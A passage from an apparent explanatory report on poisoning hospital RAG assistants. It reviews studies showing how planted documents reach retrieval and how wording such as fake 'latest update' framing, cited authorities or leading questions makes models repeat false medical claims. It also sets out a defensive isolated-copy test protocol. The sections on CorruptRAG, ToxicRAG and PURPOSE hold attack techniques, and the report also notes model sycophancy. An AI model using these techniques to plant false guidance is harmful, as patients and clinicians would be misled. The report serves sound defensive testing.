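| Planted | (2, 1.5) | 2 × 2 + 0 × 1.5 = 4 | 4 ÷ (2 × 2.5) = 0.80 |
| Genuine | (0.6, 1.5) | 2 × 0.6 + 0 × 1.5 = 1.2 | 1.2 ÷ (2 × 1.62) = 0.37 |

The planted document ranks above the genuine one on both measures, but a larger sideways movement can make the two measures rank the documents differently. With v = (0, 6), the inner product would still be 4, but the cosine similarity would drop to 0.32, below the genuine document's. Xian and colleagues ranked by inner product, so a system that uses cosine similarity might give different results.

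A second cause is that real documents often match their questions weakly, as the genuine document in this example does. The researchers measured the angle between each question's embedding and those of the five best textbook passages. With Contriever, the angle averaged about 70 degrees, close to the 68 degrees in the example. A planted document that starts with the question can therefore easily rank above the real ones.

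The published figures only partly support this explanation. The researchers say the inner product between a question and its retrieved passages is less than 25% of the question's inner product with itself. Dividing the averages in their table gives 15% to 28% for Contriever, with two of the five columns above 25%. For MedCPT, the range is 45% to 69%, and the angles are only 41 to 53 degrees. Genuine passages therefore compete much more strongly with planted documents under MedCPT, yet MedCPT returned planted documents about as often as Contriever did, or more often. The table also labels two columns "MedQA" and none "PubMedQA", which is probably a mistake.

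The signs in the table on orthogonality don't agree either. The average inner product between f(q) and the change in the embedding is listed as positive, but the average angles are 92 to 99 degrees, and an angle above 90 degrees normally gives a negative inner product. Perhaps the researchers recorded the inner products without their signs. The error would not affect the main point, because the change along the question's direction is small either way, at most about 4% of the question's inner product with itself for Contriever and 2% for MedCPT.

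A more serious difficulty is that the planted texts in the MedCPT test were probably far from perpendicular to the questions. Their inner products with the questions were 62.5 to 84.4, compared with 88.8 for a question with itself. The embedding still moved almost sideways, so the pattern holds in a case the explanation doesn't cover. Orthogonal augmentation is best treated as an observation about these retrievers, and other retrievers need to be tested for it. Xian and colleagues also used the geometry to build a detector for planted documents.

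### Newer retrievers

The two million PubMed abstracts were about 8% of the full collection of 23.9 million, so the planted documents had fewer competitors than they would in the full collection. The retrievers are also old, and newer studies suggest they are weak. *When Cases Get Rare* (2026) measured how often a retriever put the right document first for clinical questions.

| Retriever | Right document in first place |
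|---|---|
| MedCPT | 20.8% |
| Contriever | 38.5% |
| BM25 (keyword search) | 56.0% |
| BGE-large | 64.3% |

The MedCPT entry refers to the part of the model that embeds questions. If the researchers used that part for the documents too, the test understates how well MedCPT retrieves them. But *Ruling Out to Rule In* (2026), which describes MedCPT as the standard specialist retriever in earlier medical RAG research, also got its best results with BM25.

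A retriever that is better at finding the right document may still return planted ones. In *Illusions of Relevance*, Tamber and Lin (2025) tested five embedding models from the BGE, E5 and Arctic families by putting web-search questions at the start of random, unrelated passages. With one copy of the question, the passage reached the top five in 0% to 18% of trials, depending on the model. With three copies, it did so in 34% to 47%. Larger and more accurate models did not consistently retrieve these passages less often.

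These rates are far below those of Xian and colleagues, even though it is easier to reach the top five than the top two. But Sung and colleagues found that BGE-small, a smaller relative of two of Tamber and Lin's models, returned planted documents for every query. The planted texts and the size of the collections probably account for much of the difference. Sung and colleagues planted five documents per query, each containing only the query, in collections of at most 5,183 documents. Tamber and Lin added one short question to a whole passage about something else, and that passage competed with millions of others. No study has varied the retriever's age while keeping everything else constant, so it is unclear how much protection newer models provide by themselves.

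Tamber and Lin also tested the reverse case, adding an irrelevant sentence to a passage that already ranked first. When the sentence came at the end, the passage stayed in the top five in 54% to 84% of trials. This resembles the edits to popular forum threads and wiki pages, and an operator who tests only new documents would miss such edits.

The retriever's design may also affect whether a planted document is retrieved. In *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (2025), Contriever returned more planted documents than DPR, another retriever that searches by meaning. The researchers suggest that DPR may be harder to attack because it uses separate models for questions and documents. Xian and colleagues' formula uses the same f for both, so it may not describe retrievers like DPR.

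### Keyword and hybrid search

BM25, the usual formula for keyword search, scores a document higher if it contains the words of the question, especially rare ones. A planted document that repeats the question therefore matches it almost perfectly. In *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026) compared BM25 with a BGE embedding model and a graph-based retriever, which follows links between related documents. They tested 432 configurations on general-knowledge questions. The planted passages began with a sentence containing both the question and the false answer.

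BM25 returned planted documents most often. On average, the share of searches that returned one was 4 percentage points lower with BGE and 17 points lower with the graph-based retriever. Raising k from two to five raised that share by 9 points. Adding a second, clean copy of the collection pushed the planted document down by about 1.7 places on average, so extra genuine sources can make it less prominent even when they do not remove it.

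Hybrid search matches both keywords and meaning, and how well it blocks a planted document depends on how the attacker wrote it. In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) used a computer to adjust the wording of planted documents so that their embeddings were close to that of a target query. The attack used pairs of documents and succeeded only if both reached the top five results. In a collection of 67,941 computer-security posts, it succeeded in 19 of 50 trials with search by meaning alone and in none with hybrid search. The altered documents were close to the query in meaning but lacked its keywords.

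When Thornton aimed the documents at both kinds of search, hybrid search returned the pair in all 25 trials. The paper's summary gives a success rate of 20% to 44% for this attack because it counts only trials in which the documents also stayed out of the results for ordinary questions. For an operator who wants to know whether the text reached the model, 25 out of 25 is the relevant figure. But Thornton ran these trials on a sample of 2,000 posts, so the planted documents competed with fewer posts than in the first test.

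The documents in Xian and colleagues' experiment already contain the question's exact words, so adding keyword search probably wouldn't prevent their retrieval. Sung and colleagues tested this kind of document with a hybrid of BM25, a keyword search method, and latent semantic analysis, an older form of search by meaning. A single planted document reached the top ten for every scientific claim and for 88.9% of the health queries. Planting more documents mainly pushed genuine ones out of the top ten. For the scientific claims, the share of searches with at least one relevant genuine document in the top ten fell from 66.3% with no planted documents to 64.7% with one and 54.7% with five.

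### Rerankers and small chunks

The rerankers in Tamber and Lin's study often gave high ranks to unrelated passages that began with the question. These passages reached the top five in 8.5% to 37% of trials with one copy of the question, and in 42% to 61% with three copies.

Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, got much better results from rerankers after two changes. They trained the rerankers further on ordinary questions and documents from the same field, without showing them any attacks. They also added the question to every candidate before reranking, so a planted document no longer stood out by containing it. In a test with five planted documents, Zou and colleagues' attack had filled about 4.6 of the top five places on average. With either of two rerankers used this way, it filled about 1.2.

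The protection was weaker against text written to rank highly with rerankers. With one of the two rerankers, documents written without access to it filled about 2.8 places, and documents adjusted with full access to it filled about 4.2. A low retrieval rate in a test with simple documents may therefore be a poor guide to how often a skilled attacker's documents would be retrieved.

*SilentRetrieval* (2026) reports a smaller benefit from reranking. A reranker lowered the share of searches with a planted document in the top ten from 84.6% to 73.2%, and hybrid search plus a reranker lowered it to 67.3%. Larger rerankers did somewhat better than the small one but took longer. The researchers recommend reranking as one layer of defence and estimate that it adds 100 to 200 milliseconds to each search.

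Cutting documents into small chunks can also separate the question from the planted content. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) split Zou and colleagues' documents into 128-character chunks. The best chunk from a document typically kept only 32% of the whole document's similarity to the question. In a test with GPT-4o, chunking and reranking together cut the share of changed answers from 88% to 13%. An attack designed for chunks and rerankers raised it to 92%.

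Pereira and colleagues found that chunk size hardly mattered, but they compared 512 tokens with 768, and a short planted passage fits in a single chunk of either size. The 500-token chunks in the cardiology study probably wouldn't have split one either. Hospitals shouldn't choose very small chunks just to split planted passages, since small chunks also break up genuine guidelines.

### A retrieval test on an isolated copy

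Because results vary so much between systems, an operator needs to test its own combination of documents, retriever, reranker and k. A harmless sentence about a fictional person can serve as a marker in place of false medical content, since Xian and colleagues got high retrieval rates with an accounting student's contact details. Northmere's reviewer uses "Ilsa Varn painted the lighthouse door blue, reference QX-7741", after checking that neither the name nor the code appears in the knowledge base.

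The reviewer first copies the knowledge base and the search software. The copy must not connect to the live assistant or automatically send documents back to it, and it must use the same settings as the original, including any step that rewords questions. If the knowledge base contains patient records, the reviewer must either give the copy the same access controls or replace the records with invented ones.

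Next, the reviewer selects 120 questions from the assistant's logs, covering both well-covered subjects and possible data voids, and removes any patient details. The set should include both long and short questions, because the share of the wording that an attacker must guess differs greatly between them. A colleague who has not seen the test documents rewords each question. The reviewer prepares four documents for each question.

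| Test document | Contents | Situation it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Marker alone | The sentence about Ilsa Varn | Retrieval by chance |
| Exact question | The logged question, then the marker | An attacker who knows the wording |
| Reworded question | The colleague's version, then the marker | An attacker who knows only the subject |
| Edited page | A copy of a relevant genuine page with the marker added, in place of the original | Someone who can edit a trusted source |

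Sung and colleagues' control tests help show how well a harmless marker can stand in for harmful text. When they replaced malicious instructions with neutral text of the same length, BM25's results barely changed. But on the health queries, latent semantic analysis, which searches by meaning, returned the malicious version 13.3 percentage points more often than the neutral one. Northmere's reviewer should therefore repeat part of the test with the marker inside a few accurate sentences about the question's subject, because a planted medical page would probably be on topic too.

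The reviewer adds one test document, searches with the original question, records the result and removes the document before adding the next. If all the documents were present together, those written for other questions could take up places in the results. Sung and colleagues saw this when they planted documents for every health query at once. Latent semantic analysis returned at least one planted document in 96.6% of searches, but returned one meant for the current query in 80.5%.

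Searching for "QX-7741" before each trial shows whether the system has indexed the marker. Without this check, a failed upload would look like a successful defence. The reviewer should count the document as retrieved only if the chunk containing the marker reaches the model, because the system may have put the question and the marker in different chunks.

Three measures from Pereira and colleagues are useful here. The first is the marker's exposure:

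exposure = (trials with the marker in the final top-k) ÷ (all trials)

The reviewer also records the marker's rank and its score margin, which is the marker's score minus the score of the best genuine chunk. The margin alone can mislead. In the orvexaban example, the planted page had a margin of −0.03 but still reached the top three. The reviewer should therefore also compare the marker's score with that of the last genuine chunk that would have made the list without it. The orvexaban page beat that chunk by 0.07. If the system uses a reranker, the reviewer records the rank before and after reranking to see which component let the marker through.

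Suppose Northmere's results, for documents in the final top three, are as follows.

| Test document | Retrieved for | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Marker alone | 0 of 120 questions | 0% |
| Exact question | 103 of 120 | 86% |
| Reworded question | 71 of 120 | 59% |
| Edited page | 64 of 120 | 53% |

These figures are uncertain because they come from only 120 questions. Sung and colleagues estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which draws many random samples of the same size from the tested questions, allowing repeats, and recalculates the rate for each. For the reworded questions, the middle 95% of those rates would run from about 50% to 68%. A difference of a few points between two settings could easily be due to the choice of questions.

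The reviewer should compare settings using the same questions. If a trial reranker removes the marker for 22 of the reworded questions but lets it in for four others, exposure falls from 71 questions to 53, or from 59% to 44%. The reviewer also checks whether a correct genuine source is still in the top-k each time. A reranker that blocks the marker but also drops the surgical guideline would be a poor choice. The most worrying trials are those where the marker is present and the correct source is missing, as in a data void.

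The reviewer should repeat the test after any change to the embedding model, chunk size, reranker or k. A system that retrieves scans needs a separate test with altered images. At the end, the reviewer deletes the copy and searches the live knowledge base for "QX-7741" to check that no test document has reached it.

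## Testing whether the model repeats what it retrieves

A planted page that reaches the top-k meets the retrieval condition, but the model may not repeat what the page says. In the orvexaban example, the model could still answer either 48 hours or 12. If orvexaban were a real drug, the model would probably also have learned the usual interval in training.

*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) calls a clash between retrieved text and what a model learned in training a context-memory conflict. The paper predicts that models will be much surer of popular facts than of unpopular ones, so a model may repeat a false claim about a rare drug but reject the same claim about aspirin. *Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) notes that models sometimes keep to what they learned and sometimes follow the retrieved text. The outcome is therefore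 hard to predict in a single case.

According to *DenialRAG* (2026), models often follow retrieved text if it is coherent and seems authoritative, although stronger or newer models may check it more against what they learned in training. The same tendency that lets a new guideline override old training data can also lead a model to repeat a planted page.

### PoisonedRAG: five planted texts for each question

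Zou and colleagues wrote the attacker's goal as a formula in 2024:

maximize over Γ: (1/M) × Σᵢ 1[LLM(Qᵢ; E(Qᵢ; D ∪ Γ)) = Rᵢ]

M is the number of target questions, Qᵢ is one of them, and Rᵢ is the false answer the attacker wants for it. E(Qᵢ; D ∪ Γ) is the set of k top-ranked documents retrieved from the genuine documents D and the planted documents Γ. The term 1[…] equals 1 if the model gives the false answer and 0 otherwise, so the whole expression is the share of target questions on which the attack succeeds.

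The researchers could not solve this directly, because an attacker rarely has access to the model's internal values. Instead, they built each planted text P from two parts:

P = S ⊕ I

S gets the text retrieved, and I contains the false claim. A language model wrote I in about 30 words, and the researchers had it try again whenever I alone did not produce the false answer. This took fewer than three attempts on average.

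The two versions of the attack differ only in S. In the black-box version, the attacker knows nothing about the retriever and uses the target question as S. In the white-box version, the attacker has the retriever's parameters and uses software to adjust the wording of S, bringing the text's embedding closer to the question's.

Zou and colleagues planted five texts for each of 100 questions from the public sets Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO. The collections held between 2.7 and 8.8 million genuine texts. The black-box attack succeeded for 88% to 99% of questions, depending on the question set and which of eight language models wrote the answers. The white-box version did about as well, so keeping the choice of retriever secret gives an operator little protection.

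These rates come from a setting that strongly favours the attacker. The system retrieved five texts per question, and in the black-box tests 89% to 100% of the retrieved texts were planted, so the model often received no genuine text. To see how much this mattered, the researchers varied the number of planted texts among the five.

| Planted texts among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
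|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

A single planted text changed about half of the answers even with four genuine texts beside it. This result is more relevant to Northmere than the headline figure, since one upload to the shared folder is enough to add a page.

Zou and colleagues also tested the two parts of the text separately. On Natural Questions, texts that contained only the question filled all five places, but the model gave the false answer for just 3% of questions. Texts that contained only the false claim filled 48% of the places, yet the model gave the false answer for 69% of questions, so a test that measured only retrieval would have ranked the first kind as more dangerous.

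Some attacks failed because the model had also received genuine texts. Others failed because the planted text mentioned the correct answer, and the model gave that answer even when all five texts were planted.

### Reducing five documents to one

Five planted texts per question are harder to add unnoticed than one, and they usually outnumber the genuine sources. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, checked 50 ordinary searches and found that in most of them, fewer than three of the five texts returned supported the correct answer. They therefore limited their own attack, CorruptRAG, to one planted text per question.

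With the same limit, the black-box version of PoisonedRAG succeeded for 52% to 83% of questions across four GPT models and the three question sets, while CorruptRAG succeeded for 84% to 98%. Retrieval cannot explain the gap, because on Natural Questions the system retrieved 99% of the PoisonedRAG texts and 98% of the CorruptRAG texts. The difference must come from the content of the texts.

A PoisonedRAG text states the false answer, while a CorruptRAG text also presents the correct answer as outdated and the false one as the latest finding. Genuine documents then look out of date, which can lead the model to discount them. The model's training can't settle which answer is right, because the supposed change could have come after training ended. Zhang and colleagues attribute the effect to language models' tendency to trust recent information. The attack remained effective when any one of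 four key terms, such as "outdated" or "latest", was removed.

Adding more correct documents helped much less against the more fluent version of CorruptRAG than against PoisonedRAG. On Natural Questions, it cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 69% to 14%, but cut the CorruptRAG version's rate only from 95% to 81%.

Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, separated the effect of wording from the effect of retrieval. He planted either a plain contradictory passage or a CorruptRAG text for each of 921 questions and compared four system designs, all using OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. In three of the four designs, the wording accounted for most of CorruptRAG's advantage over the plain passage. The plain passage can also stand in for an honest error, such as an old policy left in a folder, so a hospital that tests both versions learns something about how ordinary mistakes affect its system.

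*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) combines a false update with a claim that authorities agree on it. Each planted text acknowledges the old answer, describes invented events that overturned it, and names institutions that supposedly accept the new one. With one text per question, the attack succeeded for 61% to 91% of questions. It matched or beat the best of four earlier attacks in all 12 combinations of question set and model.

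The highest of those rates are probably inflated. For Natural Questions, the researchers put 100 planted texts into a collection with at most 127 genuine passages. Planted texts made up 47% of the top five results, so the model received more than two on average, most of them written for other questions. MS-MARCO, with 9,139 genuine passages, was a fairer test. The attack succeeded there for 61% to 63% of questions, at most four percentage points above the best earlier attack. All four models were small, and the researchers ran each test once.

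The MS-MARCO results are still useful for comparing retrieval with its effect.

| Attack, one text per question | Searches that returned a planted text | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 88% | 34–43% |
| ToxicRAG | 66% | 61–63% |

Dividing the attack success rate by the retrieval rate suggests that the model adopted the false answer in 39% to 49% of the searches that returned a PoisonedRAG text, and in more than 90% of those that returned a ToxicRAG text. These figures are rough because Lu and colleagues counted a search as a hit even if the planted text was meant for another question.

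It is less clear how much the authorities contribute. An endorsement may influence a model because it resembles how reliable sources report a consensus, and the model usually cannot verify it with the institution. But Lu and colleagues saw little change when they varied the number of named authorities from 5 to 25. They did not report a version with none.

### Settings that raise or lower the effect

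In their comparison of 432 configurations, Pereira and colleagues also classified each answer as the planted answer, the correct answer or an abstention, meaning that the model declined to answer. The table gives the average change in percentage points. The last two abstention figures can be calculated from the other columns, since the three categories must add up to 100%.

| Change to the system | Planted answer | Correct answer | Abstention |
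|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b in place of Llama 4 Scout | +16.9 | −8.8 | −8.0 |
| BGE retriever in place of BM25 | −7.3 | +9.8 | −2.5 |
| Graph-based retriever in place of BM25 | −14.3 | +6.5 | +7.8 |
| A second, clean copy of the collection | −4.4 | +6.0 | −1.6 |
| Planting in the second copy as well | +6.2 | −6.6 | +0.4 |

The choice of language model had the largest effect on how often the system gave the planted answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b refused to answer less often than Meta's Llama 4 Scout and gave the planted answer more often. A hospital that replaces its model because staff complain about refusals could therefore make planted pages more effective, even if its knowledge base stays the same.

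The assistant gave the fewest planted answers with the graph-based retriever, but more than half of that benefit came from the assistant declining to answer, and BGE produced more correct answers. Which retriever is better depends on whether staff have another source to consult when the assistant declines.

A second copy of the collection helped only while it contained no planted text. If the attacker planted the text in both copies, the two effects together made the planted answer about 1.8 points more common than with a single collection. A mirror that automatically copies every new upload offers no such protection.

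Passing more documents to the model can make attacks more or less successful. Pereira and colleagues raised the number of retrieved documents (k) from two to five and often saw more attacks succeed, especially with weaker retrievers, because more planted texts got in. Zou and colleagues saw fewer attacks succeed when they raised k above five, because their five planted texts were already in the results and the additional texts were genuine. Even with 50 retrieved texts per question, the attack succeeded for 41% of HotpotQA questions.

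### Systems built to resolve conflicts

Some systems check the retrieved documents before they answer. Zou and colleagues tried two early designs, Self-RAG and CRAG, which assess whether the retrieved text is relevant and useful. The black-box attack still succeeded for 73% to 87% of questions. A planted text about the subject of the question is relevant, so a relevance check is unlikely to reject it.

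Newer designs check for disagreement instead. *PURPOSE* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them between February and April 2026. AstuteRAG has the model write down what it learned in training and reconcile that with the documents. FaithfulRAG checks individual facts against what the model learned in training. MADAM-RAG gives each document to a separate copy of the model and has the copies debate.

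All three work best against a text that openly contradicts what the system accepts as true. The attack in *PURPOSE* therefore plants texts that agree with the known facts and add an invented later event from which the false answer follows. Wang and colleagues had a language model rate how much planted texts conflicted with known facts, on a scale from 0 to 3. Their own texts averaged 1.1 to 1.3, and those of three earlier attacks averaged 2.0 to 2.9.

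The researchers planted one text per question and tested five language models on 100 questions from each of the three sets. Their attack had the highest success rate in 35 of the 45 combinations that included a conflict-resolving design. The next table shows how often the attack worked on Natural Questions when the planted text was among the five retrieved, averaged over the models. An answer that treated both the true and the false claim as plausible also counted as a success.

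| System | PoisonedRAG, one text | PURPOSE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 56% | 88% |
| AstuteRAG | 7% | 45% |
| FaithfulRAG | 52% | 95% |
| MADAM-RAG | 18% | 47% |

AstuteRAG stopped most direct contradictions but let through almost half of the invented updates. FaithfulRAG gave no protection against either in this test. For MADAM-RAG, the 47% includes many undecided answers, and the model gave the false answer alone in 27% of cases.

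Some of MADAM-RAG's resistance came from answering badly in general. With GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from 2025, and no planted text, it answered only 34% to 41% of questions correctly, compared with 77% to 88% for ordinary RAG. Korn's own version of MADAM-RAG also gave no usable answer to 41.4% of questions on a clean collection. His best design was a recursive language model, which writes small programs to search a large body of text piece by piece. The CorruptRAG text succeeded in 24.4% of its answers, compared with 81.9% of ordinary RAG's, although both designs were right about 92% of the time on clean data. The recursive design also read far more genuine text on each subject, which may explain part of its advantage.

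The same defence can perform very differently with another model. Under AstuteRAG, the attack in *PURPOSE* succeeded for 69% to 77% of questions with Llama 3.3 but only 8% to 23% with GPT-5.2. However, when Wang and colleagues repeated the older CorruptRAG attack on GPT-5.2 in an ordinary RAG system, without AstuteRAG, the attack succeeded for 90% to 91% of questions. With AstuteRAG, CorruptRAG also succeeded more often on GPT-5.2 than the attack in *PURPOSE* in all three question sets, so testing only the newest attack can miss the worst case. Neither Korn nor Wang and colleagues tested the leading models of late 2026.

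The comparison between attacks is slightly uneven because each used its own false answers, and some were probably easier to believe. *PURPOSE* offers better evidence than *ToxicRAG* on the effect of citing authorities. Naming specific sources, instead of vaguely citing authorities, raised the share of purely false answers by one to six percentage points. The aligned text and the invented event had larger effects.

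In ordinary RAG, the invented-update attack worked about as well on fixed facts as on changeable ones, such as who holds an office, in two of the three question sets. On MS-MARCO, it succeeded 49% of the time on fixed facts and 79% on changeable ones. All of these were general-knowledge questions, but medical guidance changes regularly, and a page announcing a new orvexaban interval would look like a routine revision. Northmere would have to confirm the change with whoever issues the guideline.

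### What to record

A single attack success rate hides most of these differences. For each trial, the tester should record five things separately.

| Measure | What to record | How to report it |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Whether the test page written for this question reached the model | Share of all trials |
| Rank | The page's place in the final list | Average over trials in which it arrived |
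| Changed answer | Whether the answer was correct without the page and false with it | Share of all trials, and of trials in which the page arrived |
| Abstention | Whether the model declined to answer | Compared with the same questions on a clean copy |
| Warning | Whether the answer told the user that sources disagree or that a claim is doubtful | Share of changed answers |

Testers should also run every question without the planted page, so that they don't blame the page for errors the system already made. In Zou and colleagues' experiment, the system answered only 70% to 83% of the questions correctly before they planted anything.

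Searching the answers for the false phrase scores them quickly but sometimes wrongly. Zou and colleagues describe an answer that assigned the false claim to an alternate universe and then gave the true one. Their software counted it as a successful attack because the false name appeared. Wang and colleagues describe the reverse case. The model was asked where the mitochondria are in a sperm cell and gave the false answer "head and midpiece", and the software found the correct word, "midpiece", inside it.

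Wang and colleagues instead had a language model label each answer as correct, false, both or neither. Its labels matched human labels on 293 of 300 answers. Warnings are harder to score. When Korn's automatic judge reported that a system had noticed a contradiction, it was right only about 48.5% of the time. What a judge model learned in training can also interfere, because the model has to reconcile it with the reference answer, as *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) points out. A person should therefore read every answer that the judge marks as containing a warning, and a sample of the rest.

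### A worked test at Northmere

Testing whether a model prefers one answer to another requires documents that disagree, and no document contradicts the harmless marker from the retrieval test. Northmere's reviewer therefore invents 40 drugs and, for each one, writes three short reference pages that agree and one test page that gives a different answer. A colleague who has not seen the test pages writes five questions about each drug, which makes 200 trials. Everything stays in the isolated copy, and the reviewer adds one test page at a time.

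On the clean copy, the assistant answers 186 questions correctly and declines the other 14. With the test pages, the invented results are as follows.

| Answer | Test page retrieved | Test page not retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| Correct only | 48 | 74 |
| False, no warning | 36 | 0 |
| False, with a warning | 9 | 0 |
| Both presented as possible | 15 | 0 |
| No answer | 12 | 6 |
| Total | 120 | 80 |

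The retrieval rate is 120 ÷ 200, or 60%. The adoption rate is the share of those 120 trials in which the assistant gave the false answer, with or without a warning: (36 + 9) ÷ 120, or 37.5%. Multiplying the two gives the overall rate:

0.60 × 0.375 = 0.225

This matches the direct count, 45 of 200 (22.5%). The reviewer checks that the assistant answered all 45 correctly on the clean copy. With the same data, the overall rate would be 18% if only false answers without a warning counted, or 30% if undecided answers counted too, so a report should state which answers it counts next to the rate.

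A high retrieval rate suggests improving the retriever or changing who can upload, while a high adoption rate suggests changing the model, its instructions or how it handles disagreement.

Suppose the reviewer then adds a reranker and the retrieval rate falls from 60% to 30%. In the new test, the assistant gives the false answer in 32 of the 60 trials in which the page is still retrieved, or 53%. The overall rate is 16%, whereas it would have been about 11% if adoption had stayed at 37.5%. Adoption rose because the reranker mostly removed test pages for questions that the reference pages match well. For the remaining questions, the reference pages match poorly, so the retrieved text often contains little that contradicts the false answer. The reviewer has to measure adoption again after every change, because the old rate may no longer apply.

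Questions about invented drugs can't test whether the model abandons something it already knows, because it learned nothing about those drugs in training and can compare the test page only with the other documents. A second set of questions about famous, harmless facts, such as the years well-known bridges opened, shows how readily it does this. The reviewer should also run each question several times, since the same model may resolve the same conflict differently from one run to the next. Part of the test should be repeated with pages that present the false answer as a recent change, because plain contradictions alone would have made AstuteRAG look almost safe.

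## Measuring the effect on diagnosis and treatment advice

Tests with invented drugs measure how readily an assistant repeats a false page, but they don't account for what the model learned about real illnesses in training. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) used 49 real health questions with evidence-based answers, 27 on general treatments, such as zinc supplements in pregnancy, and 22 on treatments for COVID-19. The questions come from the Text Retrieval Conference, a series of public tests of search systems, whose assessors had already marked web pages on each question as helpful or harmful.

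The researchers gave the documents directly to the model, so their main results measure only the generation condition.

### One false document

In the largest experiment, each model received a question and a single document. Some documents were real web pages. The others were six kinds of adversarial document that Bigdeli and colleagues had generated with a language model for an earlier project. The table shows how often GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, answered correctly when the question was neutral.

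| Document | Origin | General health | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 88.9% | 86.3% |
| Helpful | A real page with the correct answer | 98.2% | 95.3% |
| Harmful | A real page with the wrong answer | 37.7% | 70.3% |
| Paraphraser | A rephrased harmful page | 62.9% | 83.4% |
| Rewriter | A harmful page in a new style | 60.7% | 86.0% |
| Fact inversion | A helpful page with its claims reversed | 34.5% | 78.8% |
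| Imitation, other questions | New text modelled on harmful pages about other subjects | 20.5% | 59.6% |
| Imitation, same question | New text modelled on harmful pages about this question | 6.1% | 39.9% |
| Liar | New text written from only the question and the wrong answer | 4.4% | 19.2% |

The Liar documents did the most damage. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that text written from scratch is more fluent and confident because it doesn't have to follow an existing page. They do not explain why the Paraphraser and Rewriter documents did less damage than the real harmful pages they came from, but the model that reworded the pages may also have weakened their claims. A hospital that tests only reworded web misinformation could therefore underestimate the danger from text written from scratch to mislead.

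GPT-4.1 resisted falsehoods about COVID-19 much better than falsehoods about everyday remedies. The researchers think developers may have trained models more carefully on COVID-19 because it attracted so much misinformation. The real pages about COVID-19 were also all news articles, while those about remedies came from the wider web. But the gap also appeared with the Liar documents, which did not depend on existing pages.

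The other five models followed the same pattern. These are their results for neutral questions.

| Model | No document | Helpful | Harmful | Liar | Liar, COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9% | 98.2% | 37.7% | 4.4% | 19.2% |
| GPT-5 | 81.6% | 98.7% | 43.4% | 2.6% | 31.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 70.4% | 97.4% | 36.0% | 0.9% | 20.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 63.0% | 92.6% | 33.7% | 1.3% | 23.3% |
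| Phi-4 | 66.7% | 96.5% | 34.8% | 2.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 81.6% | 93.9% | 38.3% | 0.4% | 19.2% |

All columns except the last cover general health. The models scored from 63% to 89% without a document, but a harmful page lowered their scores to a narrower range of 34% to 43%. Choosing the model with the best medical knowledge would therefore have given a hospital very little extra protection.

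Another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored the answers only on whether each one took the correct side. A second model's scores closely matched Gemini's. Under this scoring, an answer that correctly recommended a treatment but gave a dangerous dose would have counted as correct.

### Mixing true and false evidence

Real systems usually give the model several documents, so the researchers also tested GPT-4.1 with various mixtures of documents. The next table combines results from three of their experiments that used Liar documents on general health. In all three, the wording of the question already leaned towards the correct answer.

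| Evidence | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One Liar document | 1.7% |
| Eight Liar passages and two helpful ones | 4.35% |
| One Liar document and one helpful one | 39.1–45.0% |
| Eight helpful passages and two Liar ones | 100% |

One helpful document greatly improved the answers, but GPT-4.1 was still wrong more than half the time. It did slightly better when the helpful document came second, but the difference was small enough to be chance. In the mixtures of ten documents, the majority always came first, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being in the majority from the effect of coming first. The sample was also small. The percentages for these mixtures match fractions of 23 questions, so 4.35% is one correct answer.

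The result in the last row looks much safer than Zou and colleagues' result, in which one planted text among five changed about half of the answers, even though a fifth of the evidence was false in both cases. However, Amirshahi and colleagues chose the helpful pages that assessors had rated most highly, whereas Zou and colleagues used whatever genuine texts the retriever found. Northmere should expect results like the last row only for subjects on which its search reliably returns several good sources.

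In another experiment, software ranked all the passages and gave GPT-4.1 the top ten. On average, more than nine of the ten were adversarial, and the model answered only 13.0% of neutral general-health questions correctly. This result is weak evidence about real knowledge bases, because more than three-quarters of the documents were adversarial before ranking.

*Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) supports the general finding with two other models and a small set of questions. When most of the passages were misleading, the models often gave wrong answers to questions they had previously answered correctly. The researchers were also concerned about the models' confidence in these answers, since a confident error may persuade a reader more easily than a hesitant one.

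### Questions that assume the falsehood

A patient who has already read a planted page may ask a question that assumes its claims are true. Amirshahi and colleagues therefore wrote three versions of each question: one neutral, one that assumed something consistent with the evidence, and one that assumed something contrary to it. When a treatment doesn't work, the user in the contrary version said their doctor had recommended it and asked how it worked.

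The false assumption lowered accuracy even without a document. On general health questions, GPT-4.1's accuracy was 92.5% when the question assumed the truth, 88.9% when it was neutral and 66.7% when it assumed the falsehood. With a harmful page, the three figures fell to 50.9%, 37.7% and 32.6%. A helpful page offset most of the effect, and accuracy was 93.0% even when the question assumed the falsehood.

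The researchers conclude that this order holds across models and datasets, but their tables contain exceptions. With Rewriter documents about COVID-19, for example, Claude 3.5 Haiku was correct more often when the question assumed the falsehood (91.2%) than when it was neutral (83.4%). Some versions of the question cited a doctor, while others said only that the user had heard the claim and didn't believe it. A model might therefore have been responding to the doctor's authority as well as to the assumption.

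*When helpfulness backfires* connects such errors to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. Hospitals should therefore include leading questions in every test. The leading question "Why is 12 hours enough for orvexaban?" may produce a different answer from the neutral question "Is it safe to stop orvexaban 12 hours before surgery?", even when the model is given the same documents.

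### Plausible errors and blatant ones

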